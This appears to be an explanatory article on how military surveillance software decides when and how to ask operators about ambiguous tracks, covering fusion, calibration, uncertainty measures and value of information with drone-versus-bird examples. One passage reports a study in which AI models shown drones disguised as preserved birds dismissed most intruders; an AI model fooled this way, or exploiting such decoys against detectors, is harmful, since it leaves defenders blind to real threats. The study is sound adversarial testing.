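# When Military Surveillance Systems Ask Their Operators for Help: Deciding, Timing and Wording Queries Under Uncertainty

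## What does it mean for a surveillance system to ask its operator a question?

Military surveillance systems combine sensors with software that detects objects, tracks their movement and estimates what they are. Armed forces use them to watch bases, borders, coastlines and airspace, usually with an operator monitoring the display at a console. The software does much of this work without the operator's help, but sometimes the evidence about an object fits two explanations about equally well. The system can then report its best guess, wait for more data, or ask the operator a question and use the answer. Research on machines that ask such questions began with mobile robots in the late 1990s and now draws on statistics and the psychology of attention.

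A small flying object near a military base is a good example, because drones and birds are hard to tell apart. *SimD3* (2026), which presents computer-generated images for training drone detectors, includes animated birds because surveillance systems often confuse them with drones at long range or in poor visibility.

### From a radar echo to a probability

Suppose the base has a radar, a receiver that listens for the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a camera that can turn and zoom. At dusk the radar picks up an echo 1,800 metres out. The Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025) would call this a detection, which it defines as a declaration that a sensor has a drone or a candidate object in its presence. The document is a briefing for American emergency services that buy such equipment, and "UAS", short for "unmanned aircraft system", is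 the official term for a drone and its controls. Depending on how its owners set the thresholds, the system may report anything in view, including birds and airliners. So far it has recorded only the echo's time, direction, distance and strength.

Tracking software links detections that plausibly come from the same object into a track, its running record of that object. A standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which Muesing (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, assumes in a design for large-area surveillance. In each cycle the filter predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and chooses an estimate between them, nearer to whichever has the smaller expected error. Each of Muesing's tracks carries an identity number, this estimate, and a covariance, a small table of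 numbers describing how large the error is likely to be in each direction. The uncertainty grows while the radar misses the object and shrinks with each new detection. In field tests that the Department of Homeland Security summarised, radars, a radio receiver and a camera located drones with average errors of roughly 11 to 16 metres. So the record at the base might now show track 41 at 1,650 metres to the north-east, moving towards the fence at 14 metres per second, with its position accurate to about 15 metres.

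Classification assigns the tracked object to a broad category, such as drone or bird, which the record itself does not show. (The department reserves "identification" for narrower distinctions, such as the exact make and model, and warns that people use the two words interchangeably.) A classifier compares the object's speed, echo or picture with examples of known types and produces type probabilities, which are the system's current estimates of how likely the object is to belong to each type. Field results vary widely. One short-range radar with a machine-learning classifier correctly classified the drone in 20 of 132 cases (15%, although the department's slides print 11%). Another radar succeeded in 66 of 112 cases, and almost all of its failures were drones it never detected. Neither figure measures how often the same equipment mistakes a bird for a drone.

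Fusion combines the evidence from several sources into one estimate. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the current odds that the object is a drone by how many times likelier the new evidence would be from a drone than from a bird. The example below applies the rule to invented numbers. It assumes that four in five small flying objects near this base are birds and the rest are drones, so the odds of a drone start at 1 to 4.

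| Evidence on track 41 | Likelihood from a drone relative to a bird | Probability of a drone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 20% |
| Radar: steady speed, straight course | 3 times | 43% |
| Radio receiver: no control signal | half | 27% |
| Camera: small dark shape, blurred | 2.5 times | 48% |

The silent radio lowers the probability but doesn't rule out a drone, because one on a pre-programmed route may not transmit at all. Multiplying in this way also assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, but the same fog can mislead two cameras at once. A bird or an aircraft crossing the field of view can also draw a camera away from the object it should be checking, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), technical advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

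The system has now used every sensor, and it has a precise position but close to even odds on what is there.

### A query and its near relations

A query is a request, initiated by the system, for the operator's judgement about one object. For track 41, the system might show the camera picture with the words "Drone or bird?" underneath. It continues detecting and tracking in the meantime, and uses the answer as further evidence to update the type probabilities.

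An alarm also begins with the system, but it only directs attention. The FAA describes radars and radio receivers that alert the operator to a detection, prompting further investigation. Identifying the object is then entirely the operator's job, and the software may never receive the result in a usable form. In the same advice, the FAA says that airports will probably need dedicated, specially trained staff to pick out false positives.

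A request for approval is easier to mistake for a query, since an operator may answer either with a yes or a no. "Shall I keep the camera on track 41?" is a request for permission. The operator may refuse because the camera is needed more urgently elsewhere, and that refusal is no evidence of whether the object is a bird. If the software treated it as evidence of a bird, it would corrupt its estimate.

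In a full handover, the operator takes over and the system stops deciding. Muesing's design falls between a full handover and a query. When its calculations favour asking for help, the software passes a single track to the operator, who can make several judgements in a row ("it is type 2", "it is not type 4") before releasing it. The software's starting probabilities for that track stay fixed while the operator has it, but the software still uses the operator's judgements in a calculation, and the operator never controls the sensors or the other tracks.

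Operators also speak without being asked. Muesing distinguishes information that the operator "pushes" to the system from information that the system "pulls" by asking. This matters for design because a system that only pulls will miss whatever it had no reason to ask about. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares pushing and pulling. A simulated drone searched for a moving target on the ground while 36 volunteers, one at a time, watched seven camera feeds from around the area. On its own, the drone caught the target in less than half of its runs. When the volunteers could only answer its questions ("Is the target North of the Farm?"), it succeeded in 77.8% of runs. When they could only offer remarks unprompted, the figure was 88.9%, and when they could do both, it was 97.2%.

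The gap between answering and volunteering is four runs out of 36, which is too small to conclude much from, and the task was finding an object rather than classifying one. The experiment does support letting people both answer questions and volunteer information. The people helped so much because they could see through seven cameras that the drone could not.

### Why a person might have the answer

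At the base, the operator and the classifier may well have the same blurred picture, so the operator's advantage has to come from something other than a better view. The operator may know the context, for example that gulls cross the fence every evening on their way back from a rubbish tip, or that the engineers have booked a survey flight. The operator may also have read an intelligence report that nobody has entered into the software, or may recognise a visual cue so odd that no one thought to put it in the training data.

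Being human is a weaker qualification for answering a surveillance system's questions than it used to be. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested two AI models by giving them pictures and flight data of approaching objects in a deliberately simplified simulation of a defended area. With ordinary pictures, the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did well; in one arrangement it dismissed every bird and almost never dismissed an intruding drone. The researchers then swapped in photographs of real drones built from the bodies of preserved birds. The share of decisions in which the model disregarded the intruders rose from 1% to 59% in one arrangement and from 16% to 61% in another. Three of the four photographs contained obvious clues, with two showing the "bird" in somebody's hand and one showing it on an office desk. Some of the disguised drones also flew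 faster than any bird in the simulation could, and the models were given their speeds.

Adding one sentence, which warned that some intruders might be disguised as birds, reduced the stronger model's figures to 0% and 25%. It helped the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, much less, and that model still ignored or played down roughly half of the disguised intruders. Ullah and colleagues did not test people on the pictures, so the experiment cannot show that an operator would have done better. But it does show how much one line of intelligence can help, and an operator who attended the morning briefing may have that information when the classifier does not. If the staff know about the disguise beforehand, however, they can enter the warning into the software, so that the system only needs to ask the operator for knowledge that nobody thought to enter.

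People know useful things, but they detect fewer and fewer signals the longer they watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces research on this decline to 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He went on to show the decline in the laboratory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

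Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or simply stop looking at the display. A direct question about track 41 should help with reluctance and wandering attention, because it identifies the object and requires a reply, but it could do little for a reduced ability to detect signals. This is an inference from the theory, and Mackworth's interruptions were telephone calls, not queries. There is also a simpler objection to constant watching. Muesing argues that having the operator "babysit" the automation uses a scarce person's time on tracks the software can handle, while leaving the operator out altogether wastes what the operator knows.

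### Collaborative control

The idea that a machine might call on a person as it would on one of its own components owes much to *Collaborative Control*, a 1999 paper by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Remote driving at the time put the human in command of the robot. *Collaborative Control* proposed instead that the robot should work as a peer and make requests of the human, described as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like the robot's other noisy modules.

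Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, list ten questions that a robot could ask its driver. The robots were small wheeled vehicles with sonar and a camera, driven from a pocket computer. A robot could send a camera image and ask "Can I drive through?" It could also ask how fast to go in a cluttered space, whether to switch its safeguards back on, what the temperature limit should be, or whether somebody could come and help because its motors had stalled. Only one of the ten, "Is this a rock?", directly asks what an object is. The rest are requests for information, permission or physical help. In one trial, the researchers stood a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar registered an obstacle, so the robot stopped, sent the driver a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The driver answered yes, and the robot drove on.

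*Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (2003) describes an indoor test that was the nearest Fong, Thorpe and Baur came to guarding a base. A robot parked near a door compared successive camera frames. When a person walked in, it sent the operator the image with a box around the movement and the question "Motion detected. Is this an intruder?" The message also included a note that the robot would follow the person if the operator answered yes. Combining a query with a request for approval in this way is awkward, because an operator who recognises an intruder but wants the robot to stay by the door cannot answer truthfully without sending it after the person.

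*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) reports a small study of how people respond to a robot's questions. Eight volunteers drove a robot around a laboratory while the researchers watched and interviewed them. Novices found that the questions helped them understand the robot's problems, but experts grew tired of answering. One driver, asked for a new temperature limit, set it very high to avoid being asked again, and another began ignoring the robot until it would not move. A study of eight people in one laboratory cannot show how common these reactions are, but its conclusion that human assistance is a limited resource and needs careful management has shaped later work.

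### Four decisions

Any system that can ask its operator questions has to decide whether to ask. In collaborative control, this was largely left to the robot's modules, each of which raised a question when it ran into trouble. Later designs, including Muesing's, compute the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision, and weigh it against the drawbacks of asking. If the guards would respond to a drone and a bird in the same way, the answer has no value, even when the system is as unsure as a 48% chance of a drone.

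The system also has to decide what to ask. Fong and colleagues allowed two forms, a yes-or-no question and a request for a number. For track 41, the system could ask for the type, whether the wings are flapping, or whether anyone has a flight booked, and an operator may be able to answer only one of these.

Choosing when to ask is harder with a moving object than with a parked robot. At 14 metres per second, track 41 covers 1,650 metres in about two minutes. Waiting may produce a sharper picture, or it may delay the answer until it is no longer useful. The robots' software held its questions until the driver signalled readiness, put the urgent ones first and deleted any that had expired.

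Finally, the system must decide how far to believe the answer. Fong and colleagues gave each class of user a fixed accuracy score, from 30 for a novice to 100 for an expert, and the robot put its most safety-critical question only to people at the top of the scale. A system that works in probabilities can treat the operator as a human sensor with its own error rates. Suppose the operator answers "drone" for 90% of drones and for 20% of birds. The answer "drone" then multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability from 48% to 81%. A system that treated the answer as certain would raise the probability to 100%, and in cases like this one it would be wrong nearly one time in five. Even 81% is too high if the operator judged from the same blurred picture that the classifier had already scored, because the system then counts that picture twice.

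## How can the system tell that it is unsure?

Track 41's 48% chance of being a drone clearly indicates doubt. The harder cases are objects that the classifier labels wrongly with 97% confidence. A system that asks only when it is in doubt will never ask about those, so the usefulness of its questions depends on how well it measures doubt. Engineers can choose from several measures, but each misses some cases.

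### Doubt in the type probabilities

The simplest measure is the top type probability, which is the probability of the most likely type. For track 41, the most likely type is a bird, at 52%. Designers can pick a threshold, say 80%, and have the system ask the operator about every track whose top type probability is below it.

The top probability doesn't show how the rest is divided among the other types. Suppose the system distinguishes drones, birds, balloons and light aircraft. One track is 50% drone and 50% bird, while another is 50% drone with the other half spread evenly over the remaining types. Both have a top probability of 50%, but the second track is more uncertain. Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all the types, reflects this difference. It ranges from zero, when one type has 100%, to a maximum when all types are equally likely. The first track has an entropy of 1 bit and the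 second 1.8 bits. With only two types, entropy and top probability rank tracks by uncertainty in the same order, so designers can use either.

Both measures depend on a list of types whose probabilities must add up to 100%. If a kite drifts past the fence and kites are not on the list, the classifier must still divide the 100% among drone, bird, balloon and aircraft, and may well give 97% to one of them.

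### Calibration

A threshold of 80% means little unless judgements given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. To measure it, engineers run the classifier on objects whose types they already know, group its judgements by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each group, is the expected calibration error. If 600 judgements average 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, and another 400 average 70% confidence and 60% of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

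Modern neural networks are often overconfident. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues (2017) with this finding and with evidence that a simple correction called temperature scaling helps. The correction divides the network's raw scores by a single number, T, before turning them into probabilities. When there are only two possible types, this is the same as taking the T-th root of the odds, so a T of 2 turns odds of 19 to 1 (95%) into 4.4 to 1 (81%). Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of objects whose types are known. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduced one standard image classifier's calibration error from 4.16% to 1.14% on everyday photographs like those in its training data.

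To choose which tracks to query, the system needs a measure of doubt that is higher on its errors than on its correct judgements. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Since four in five small objects near the base are birds, software that answered "bird, 80%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for every track. Researchers score a measure of doubt with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error is given more doubt than a randomly chosen correct judgement. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

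One baseline in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) combined a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver to detect drones, and it was right about 92% of the time. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 15.4% to 5.7%, but the AUROC stayed at 49.6% because rescaling every confidence in the same way cannot change their order. The AUROC is a rough figure, since the errors came from a handful of the 33 test recordings. Still, a system like this could state its average accuracy fairly well and be unable to identify which tracks to ask about.

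### Several models, or several answers

Another approach is to train several copies of the classifier from different random starting points and see whether they agree. If five copies all give a track a 50% chance of being a drone, the picture is probably ambiguous. If they give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not determine how to classify such a picture. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* also cites a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which groups of models stayed calibrated when conditions changed, while after-the-fact corrections fell short.

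Five models need roughly five times the computing of one. A less demanding approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single model repeatedly with some of its connections randomly switched off. With either method, models trained on the same pictures can be wrong together. All five might well misidentify a drone built from a preserved bird, like those in Ullah and colleagues' photographs.

Conformal prediction produces a short list of types where a classifier would normally give one, and it guarantees how often the list will include the right type. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that it needs a trained classifier and a separate batch of known examples. Suppose engineers have 99 past tracks of known type and will accept a 10% miss rate. They score each track as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the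 correct type, so worse misjudgements score higher, and rank the scores from lowest to highest. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the rule for choosing a cutoff, which is to add one to the number of examples, multiply by the required hit rate, and round up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.65, the list for a new track includes every type with a probability of at least 35%.

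Track 41 would get the list "drone, bird", and a track with a 90% score for bird would get "bird" alone. When a list has two entries, the system can query the operator and offer those entries as the options. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) extends the method to objects in images and adds a safety margin around the box that marks the object's position.

The guarantee holds only on average, as *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) notes in an application to space launchers. With four birds to every drone, the lists could include the right answer for 98% of birds but only 60% of drones, and the overall rate would still be just above 90%. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each type if they have enough recorded drones. The guarantee also assumes that old and new tracks are interchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together.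 A hundred frames of the same gull or a change of season would break that assumption. The lists also can't include the true type if it is missing from the system's vocabulary.

### Ambiguity and lack of evidence

A 50% probability can mean that two types of object look alike or that the system knows too little about what it is seeing. The difference matters to designers because more training examples may fix a lack of knowledge but will not make a blurred gull look less like a blurred drone. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) found that image models' uncertainty from lack of knowledge shrank as the training set grew and rose sharply on images very unlike those in training, while uncertainty from ambiguity in the images stayed about the same as the training set grew.

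*AVID* (2026), a collection of colour and infrared images of tiny flying targets, includes a measure of how much birds and drones look alike. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the image features of birds and another to those of drones, and computes a distance D between them. If birds and drones are equally common and the distributions fit the data, the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most half of e^−D. That limit is 50% when the distributions coincide, 18% at a distance of 1 and 7% at a distance of 2. Where the overlap is large, the system needs a better sensor or an operator who knows something the picture doesn't show.

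Evidential methods are meant to report both kinds of doubt from a single network. For each type k, the network outputs an amount of evidence, e_k, which is zero or more. With K types, the total S is the sum of all the evidence plus K. The belief in type k is b_k = e_k / S, and the uncertainty is u = K / S, so the beliefs and u add to 1. Suppose the types are drone, bird and balloon. Evidence of 49, 48 and 0 gives beliefs of 0.49, 0.48 and 0, with u at only 0.03, because there is plenty of evidence but it is split almost evenly between drone and bird. Evidence of 1, 1 and 0 gives beliefs of 0.2, 0.2 and 0, with u at 0.6, because there is little evidence for any type.

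*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses these quantities to decide when to consult a person. The study, partly funded by the US Army Research Office, simulates a surveillance mission in which ground robots photograph objects and software classifies the pictures. When u exceeds a threshold, the software asks a human analyst for the probability, a, of each type. The final estimate is b + a·u, so the analyst's answer determines how u, the share the evidence left unassigned, is divided among the types.

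The table applies the formula to invented cases with three types.

| Case | Beliefs b | u | Operator's prior a | Result b + a·u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little evidence, operator certain of type 2 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| Little evidence, operator has no idea | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23) |
| Strong evidence, operator certain of type 2 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.05) | 0.05 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) |
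| Lookalikes, operator certain of type 2 | (0.49, 0.48, 0) | 0.03 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.49, 0.51, 0) |

In the top row, the operator's answer turns a lead for type 1 into a clear win for type 2. When the evidence for type 1 is strong, the same answer leaves type 1 ahead. An operator who is certain of type 2 can overturn type 1 only if u is larger than type 1's lead, and here u is 0.05 and the lead is 0.50. That is reasonable when the evidence is good, but when the classifier has confidently mistaken a decoy for a bird, the operator cannot correct the mistake, even by speaking up unasked.

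The rule has a different weakness in the lookalike row, where the operator's answer would settle a near tie, but u is 0.03, so the system would never ask. Track 41 could easily be such a case. A system using this rule would need a second trigger, such as entropy, to catch near ties.

The formula also does not account for the operator's accuracy. Suppose the operator names the right type 90% of the time and divides the errors evenly between the other two. Starting from the estimate in the "no idea" row, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of type 2 to 90%, whereas Wan and colleagues' formula raises it only to 60%. If u were 0.9, the operator's answer would almost entirely determine the result, whether the operator was an expert or a novice.

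This all assumes that u measures what its name suggests, and the evidence for that is poor. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a wide class of these methods, the uncertainty does not fall to zero even with unlimited training data, although uncertainty from a lack of knowledge should. It concludes that the methods actually work as detectors of unusual inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the values are relative. A u of 0.4 may mean more doubt than a u of 0.2, but it doesn't mean that 40% of anything is missing, so engineers have to find the threshold by testing on their own data.

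Golovchits and colleagues found that u added nothing useful in drone detection. In their test with camera, sound and radio, evidential training raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but plain entropy identified errors at least as well as u. In a separate test with colour and infrared cameras, u had an AUROC of 82% among the confident detections, compared with 87% for the ordinary detection score, and the margins of error overlapped.

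Combining sensors can make the system worse at recognizing its own uncertainty. Under Dempster's rule, the usual way to merge evidential outputs, the merged u can never be larger than either sensor's own. Suppose the radar assigns 0.9 to "drone" and the camera assigns 0.9 to "bird", each with u at 0.1. The merged beliefs are 0.47 each, and u falls to 0.05. Although the sensors contradict each other, the system is now less likely to ask for help than it was with only one of them.

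### The errors that no one asks about

Even a good trigger leaves some errors that the operator never sees. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tracks, the system is confident about 800 and wrong on 3% of those. It is doubtful about the other 200 and wrong on 35% of them. The operator is right 90% of the time, and the system adopts every answer the operator gives.

| Tracks the operator judges | Errors among the 800 confident | Errors among the 200 doubtful | Total errors |
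|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 70 | 94 |
| The 200 doubtful tracks | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| All 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Asking about the doubtful tracks removes more than half of the errors. Choosing 200 tracks at random would leave about 95, slightly worse than not asking at all, so the benefit comes almost entirely from the choice of tracks. But the 24 confident errors remain, and they would remain if the operator were perfect. Lowering the bar for asking doesn't help much, since only one confident track in 33 is wrong and the operator is wrong on one in ten. (The count treats a missed drone and a misnamed gull as equally bad, and assumes that the operator's accuracy holds up over 200 questions.)

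The calculation also assumes that errors are rarer among the confident tracks. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that withholding the least confident judgements improves the accuracy of the rest at every threshold only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Doku calls a violation of this condition an "inversion zone". If the tracks above 99% confidence included a batch of successful decoys and were right only 80% of the time, while those between 90% and 99% were right 95% of the time, raising the threshold to 99% would send the more accurate judgements to the operator and keep the less accurate ones.

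The theorem is simple, as Doku says, and the comparison of missing data with changing conditions is more useful. With film ratings, Doku measured confidence by how many past ratings the system had. For users new to the system, the typical prediction error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system withheld up to a quarter of its predictions. When Doku trained the system on older ratings and tested it on newer ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 and then rose to 1.035, worse than withholding nothing. Having many past ratings from a viewer doesn't help once the viewer's taste has changed. Measuring confidence by disagreement among five models worked better on the same test, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small reversal.

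Doku tested only films, shopping sessions and hospital records, which are very different from radar data. Still, it would be easy for a base to check for inversions, where accuracy falls as confidence rises. When Doku sorted 10,000 hospital cases into five bands of confidence, accuracy rose with each band, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. Engineers could do the same with recorded tracks if somebody later established what each object was, but nobody is likely to have checked the tracks to which the system assigned high confidence.

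### Unfamiliar objects

An unfamiliar object is one unlike anything in the training data, such as the kite. To test whether software can spot such objects, researchers usually train a classifier with one type of object left out, then check whether its uncertainty score rises for objects of that type.

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) does this with satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. The researchers tried six pretrained models on two datasets and reported the best result for each measure. Doubt based on the top probability had an AUROC between 42% and 75%. In three of the six tests it was below 50%, meaning the software was typically more confident about unfamiliar ships than familiar ones. Monte Carlo dropout scored between 49% and 52%, perhaps because the researchers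 applied it only to the last layers of the network.

The most successful measure was the distance between a new image's features and the nearest average, where the software computes one average for each known type. This reached 88% for tankers in the sharper dataset, but only 48% for tankers in the coarser one, which is no better than guessing. Distance was also nearly useless for detecting when the software had mistaken one known type for another. A system that has to catch both unfamiliar objects and lookalikes therefore probably needs a separate measure for each.

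Sonar results are no more encouraging. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, tested methods for recognising ships by sound in changing sea conditions while rejecting types that were not in the training data. Their own method, the best of those they compared, separated known from unknown types with an AUROC of 67% to 68% and wrongly rejected 27% to 32% of the clips from known types. If every rejection led to a query, the operator would be questioned needlessly about roughly three in ten clips of known types.

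In many of those rejections, the software treated a ship as an unknown type when only the individual vessel was new. The method rejected 45% of test clips from new vessels of a familiar type, compared with 30% of clips from vessels that also appeared in training. An operator who receives such a query may reasonably find it obvious that the vessel is a cargo ship and wonder why the system asked.

Whether a classifier flags an image as unfamiliar can even depend on chance differences between training runs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared four trained copies of one classifier on simulated radar images of vehicles, taken from a slightly wider range of angles than the reference set. One copy flagged 48% of the images as outliers and another flagged 92%, although the copies generally classified such images well. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic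 Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, still lists uncertainty and unfamiliar targets among the topics for future research.

### Drifting conditions

Familiar objects can also become hard to recognise when the sensor, the weather or the season changes. Awais and colleagues trained their six models on one ship dataset and tested them on the other. One model was right 64.5% of the time overall, but it called nearly everything a cargo ship, so it recognised almost every cargo ship and no tankers or fishing boats.

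Calibration also suffers, and a correction fitted under earlier conditions does not repair it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested one such correction, temperature scaling, on models for satellite images. The researchers fitted it on clear images and then added simulated cloud. At a moderate level of cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. A base that calibrates its camera in June would be wise to recalibrate it before the November fog.

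Some methods adapt automatically to the most recent data. This can reduce accuracy when those data all concern one object. Hu and colleagues tested such methods on batches of 16 sound clips. When the clips came from many ships in random order, accuracy was about 72%. When the clips arrived in their natural order, a whole batch often came from a single passing ship, and accuracy dropped to about 42%, below the 69% of a model that did not adapt.

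The same work contains a way to tell drift from an unfamiliar object. The software keeps its last 600 strangeness scores and tracks their lower quartile, the value that a quarter of them fall below. A few odd vessels would raise only the highest scores. If the lower quartile rises too, ordinary traffic has started to look strange, probably because the sea or the equipment has changed. Hu and colleagues' system then switches to a different detector. A system that asks questions could also stop asking about ships one by one and tell the operator that the sensor needs attention.

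### Where it is, and which one it is

As well as being unsure of an object's type, a tracking system can be wrong about the object's position or about which object it is following. Either mistake can undermine a query.

The Kalman filter's covariance, which describes the likely position error, shrinks with each new measurement because the filter treats the errors as independent, so that they average out. Averaging sixteen independent measurements, each with a typical error of 16 metres, reduces the error to about 4 metres. But if a tilted antenna adds the same 16 metres to every measurement, the average is still off by 16 metres. Gurung and Sathananthan (2026), in *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals*, found this fault in a simulation that used a mobile phone network as a radar to follow three drones. The tracker reported altitude errors of 5 to 16 metres when the measurements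 justified only 13 to 23 metres. Keeping the reported error from shrinking below what one measurement justified also improved the estimates, and the spread of one drone's altitude error fell from 18.5 to 7.3 metres.

Association, the matching of detections to tracks, is another source of doubt. Suppose a new detection lies 20 metres from the filter's predicted position for track 41 and 25 metres from its predicted position for track 42, with a typical error of 15 metres in every direction. If the detection must belong to one of them and both were equally likely to produce it, the odds are only about 62 to 38 in favour of track 41, so a picture of that detection is weak evidence about either track. If the system assigns it to the wrong one, the type probabilities of the two objects become mixed, and the error may not show up in either the top probability or the entropy.

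This was the main problem in Gurung and Sathananthan's simulation. In 74% of the measurement intervals, the same detection was the closest one to two of the three drones. One drone was detectable in 73% of intervals, but the tracker followed it for only 13% of its flight. In one run, the three drones appeared in a mock command system as four separate objects.

The simulated radar also sent a confidence value with each report. Gurung and Sathananthan warn that the value refers only to whether something was present at that spot at that moment, not to the chance that the track has followed one real object throughout. A command system that read it as that chance would be most overconfident where the drones were hardest to tell apart. Queries need the same caution, because if tracks 41 and 42 have swapped places since the operator last looked, an accurate answer about the bird in the picture will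 go into the drone's record.

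## When is an answer worth the cost of asking?

A measure of doubt identifies tracks that the system may have misjudged, but it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be or whether an answer would change the decision. The value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision, accounts for both. The system should ask if that value exceeds the harm of interrupting the operator.

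### The calculation

Suppose the system at the base has to decide whether to alert the guards, who would then go and look. Failing to alert them about a drone costs 10 units, alerting them about a bird costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. The operator correctly identifies 90% of drones and 90% of birds. A new object, track 43, has a 5% chance of being a drone.

Without an answer, staying silent has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and raising the alert has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so staying silent is better.

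The next step is to work out what the system would do after each answer. The operator would say "drone" for 90% of drones and 10% of birds, which comes to 14% of the time (0.045 + 0.095). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a drone would then rise to 32%, and the system would raise the alert, at an expected cost of 0.679. The other 86% of the time, the operator would say "bird". The chance of a drone would fall to 0.6%, and the system would stay silent, at an expected cost of 0.058.

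The expected loss after asking, averaged over the two answers, is 0.14 × 0.679 + 0.86 × 0.058, or 0.145. Without asking it is 0.5, so the answer is worth 0.355. The system should ask if the loss from interrupting the operator is less than that, which is roughly a third of the loss from a false alert.

In symbols, where C(a, s) is the cost of action a when the object is of type s, and y is the operator's answer:

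value = min_a Σ_s P(s) C(a, s) − Σ_y P(y) min_a Σ_s P(s | y) C(a, s)

If the chance of a drone is instead 50%, the expected loss is 5 for staying silent and 0.5 for raising an alert, so the system raises the alert if it doesn't ask. If it asks and the operator says "drone", it still raises the alert. If the operator says "bird", the chance of a drone falls to 10%, where the expected loss is 0.9 for an alert and 1 for silence, so it still raises the alert. Neither answer changes the decision, so asking has no value.

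| Chance of a drone | Best action without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Silence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% (track 43) | Silence | 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.355 |
| 10% | Alert | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 20% | Alert | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 48% (track 41) | Alert | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 50% | Alert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With these costs, an alert is the better choice once the chance of a drone passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. An answer is most valuable near that point, where it can most easily change the decision. A single answer has no value below 1.1% or above 47.4%, so track 41, the original close call, is just outside the range in which the system should ask.

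### Why low confidence is the wrong trigger

A system that queries every track with a top type probability below 80% would ask about the object at 50%, where the answer is worthless. It would also skip track 43 because it is 95% confident that the track is a bird, even though it should ask about that one.

The value of information also gives a reason to ask about some of the confident errors that a doubt-based trigger misses. If the system is 97% confident that an object is a bird, an answer is still worth 0.17 units. In the earlier hypothetical, the system made 24 errors on 800 confident tracks, and the operator would have made 80. If the system had called all 800 objects birds and the 24 errors were drones, those errors would cost 240 units. The operator would miss two or three of the drones and mistake about 78 birds for drones, at a total cost of about 102 units. Having the operator judge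 every track would more than triple the number of errors but cut their cost by more than half, although it would take 800 questions.

But the calculation depends on the type probabilities. If the classifier gives a well-made decoy a 0.5% chance of being a drone, the answer appears to be worth nothing and the system won't ask.

Low confidence is the right trigger for a query only when both kinds of error cost the same and the operator recognises both types equally reliably. Suppose each error costs 1 unit and the operator is always right. Without an answer, the expected cost is 1 minus the probability of the most likely type. An answer reduces that cost to zero, so the answer's value is also 1 minus that probability. If an interruption costs 0.2, the system should ask whenever its confidence is below 80%. If the operator is right 90% of the time on both types, the same rule applies with a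 threshold of 70%.

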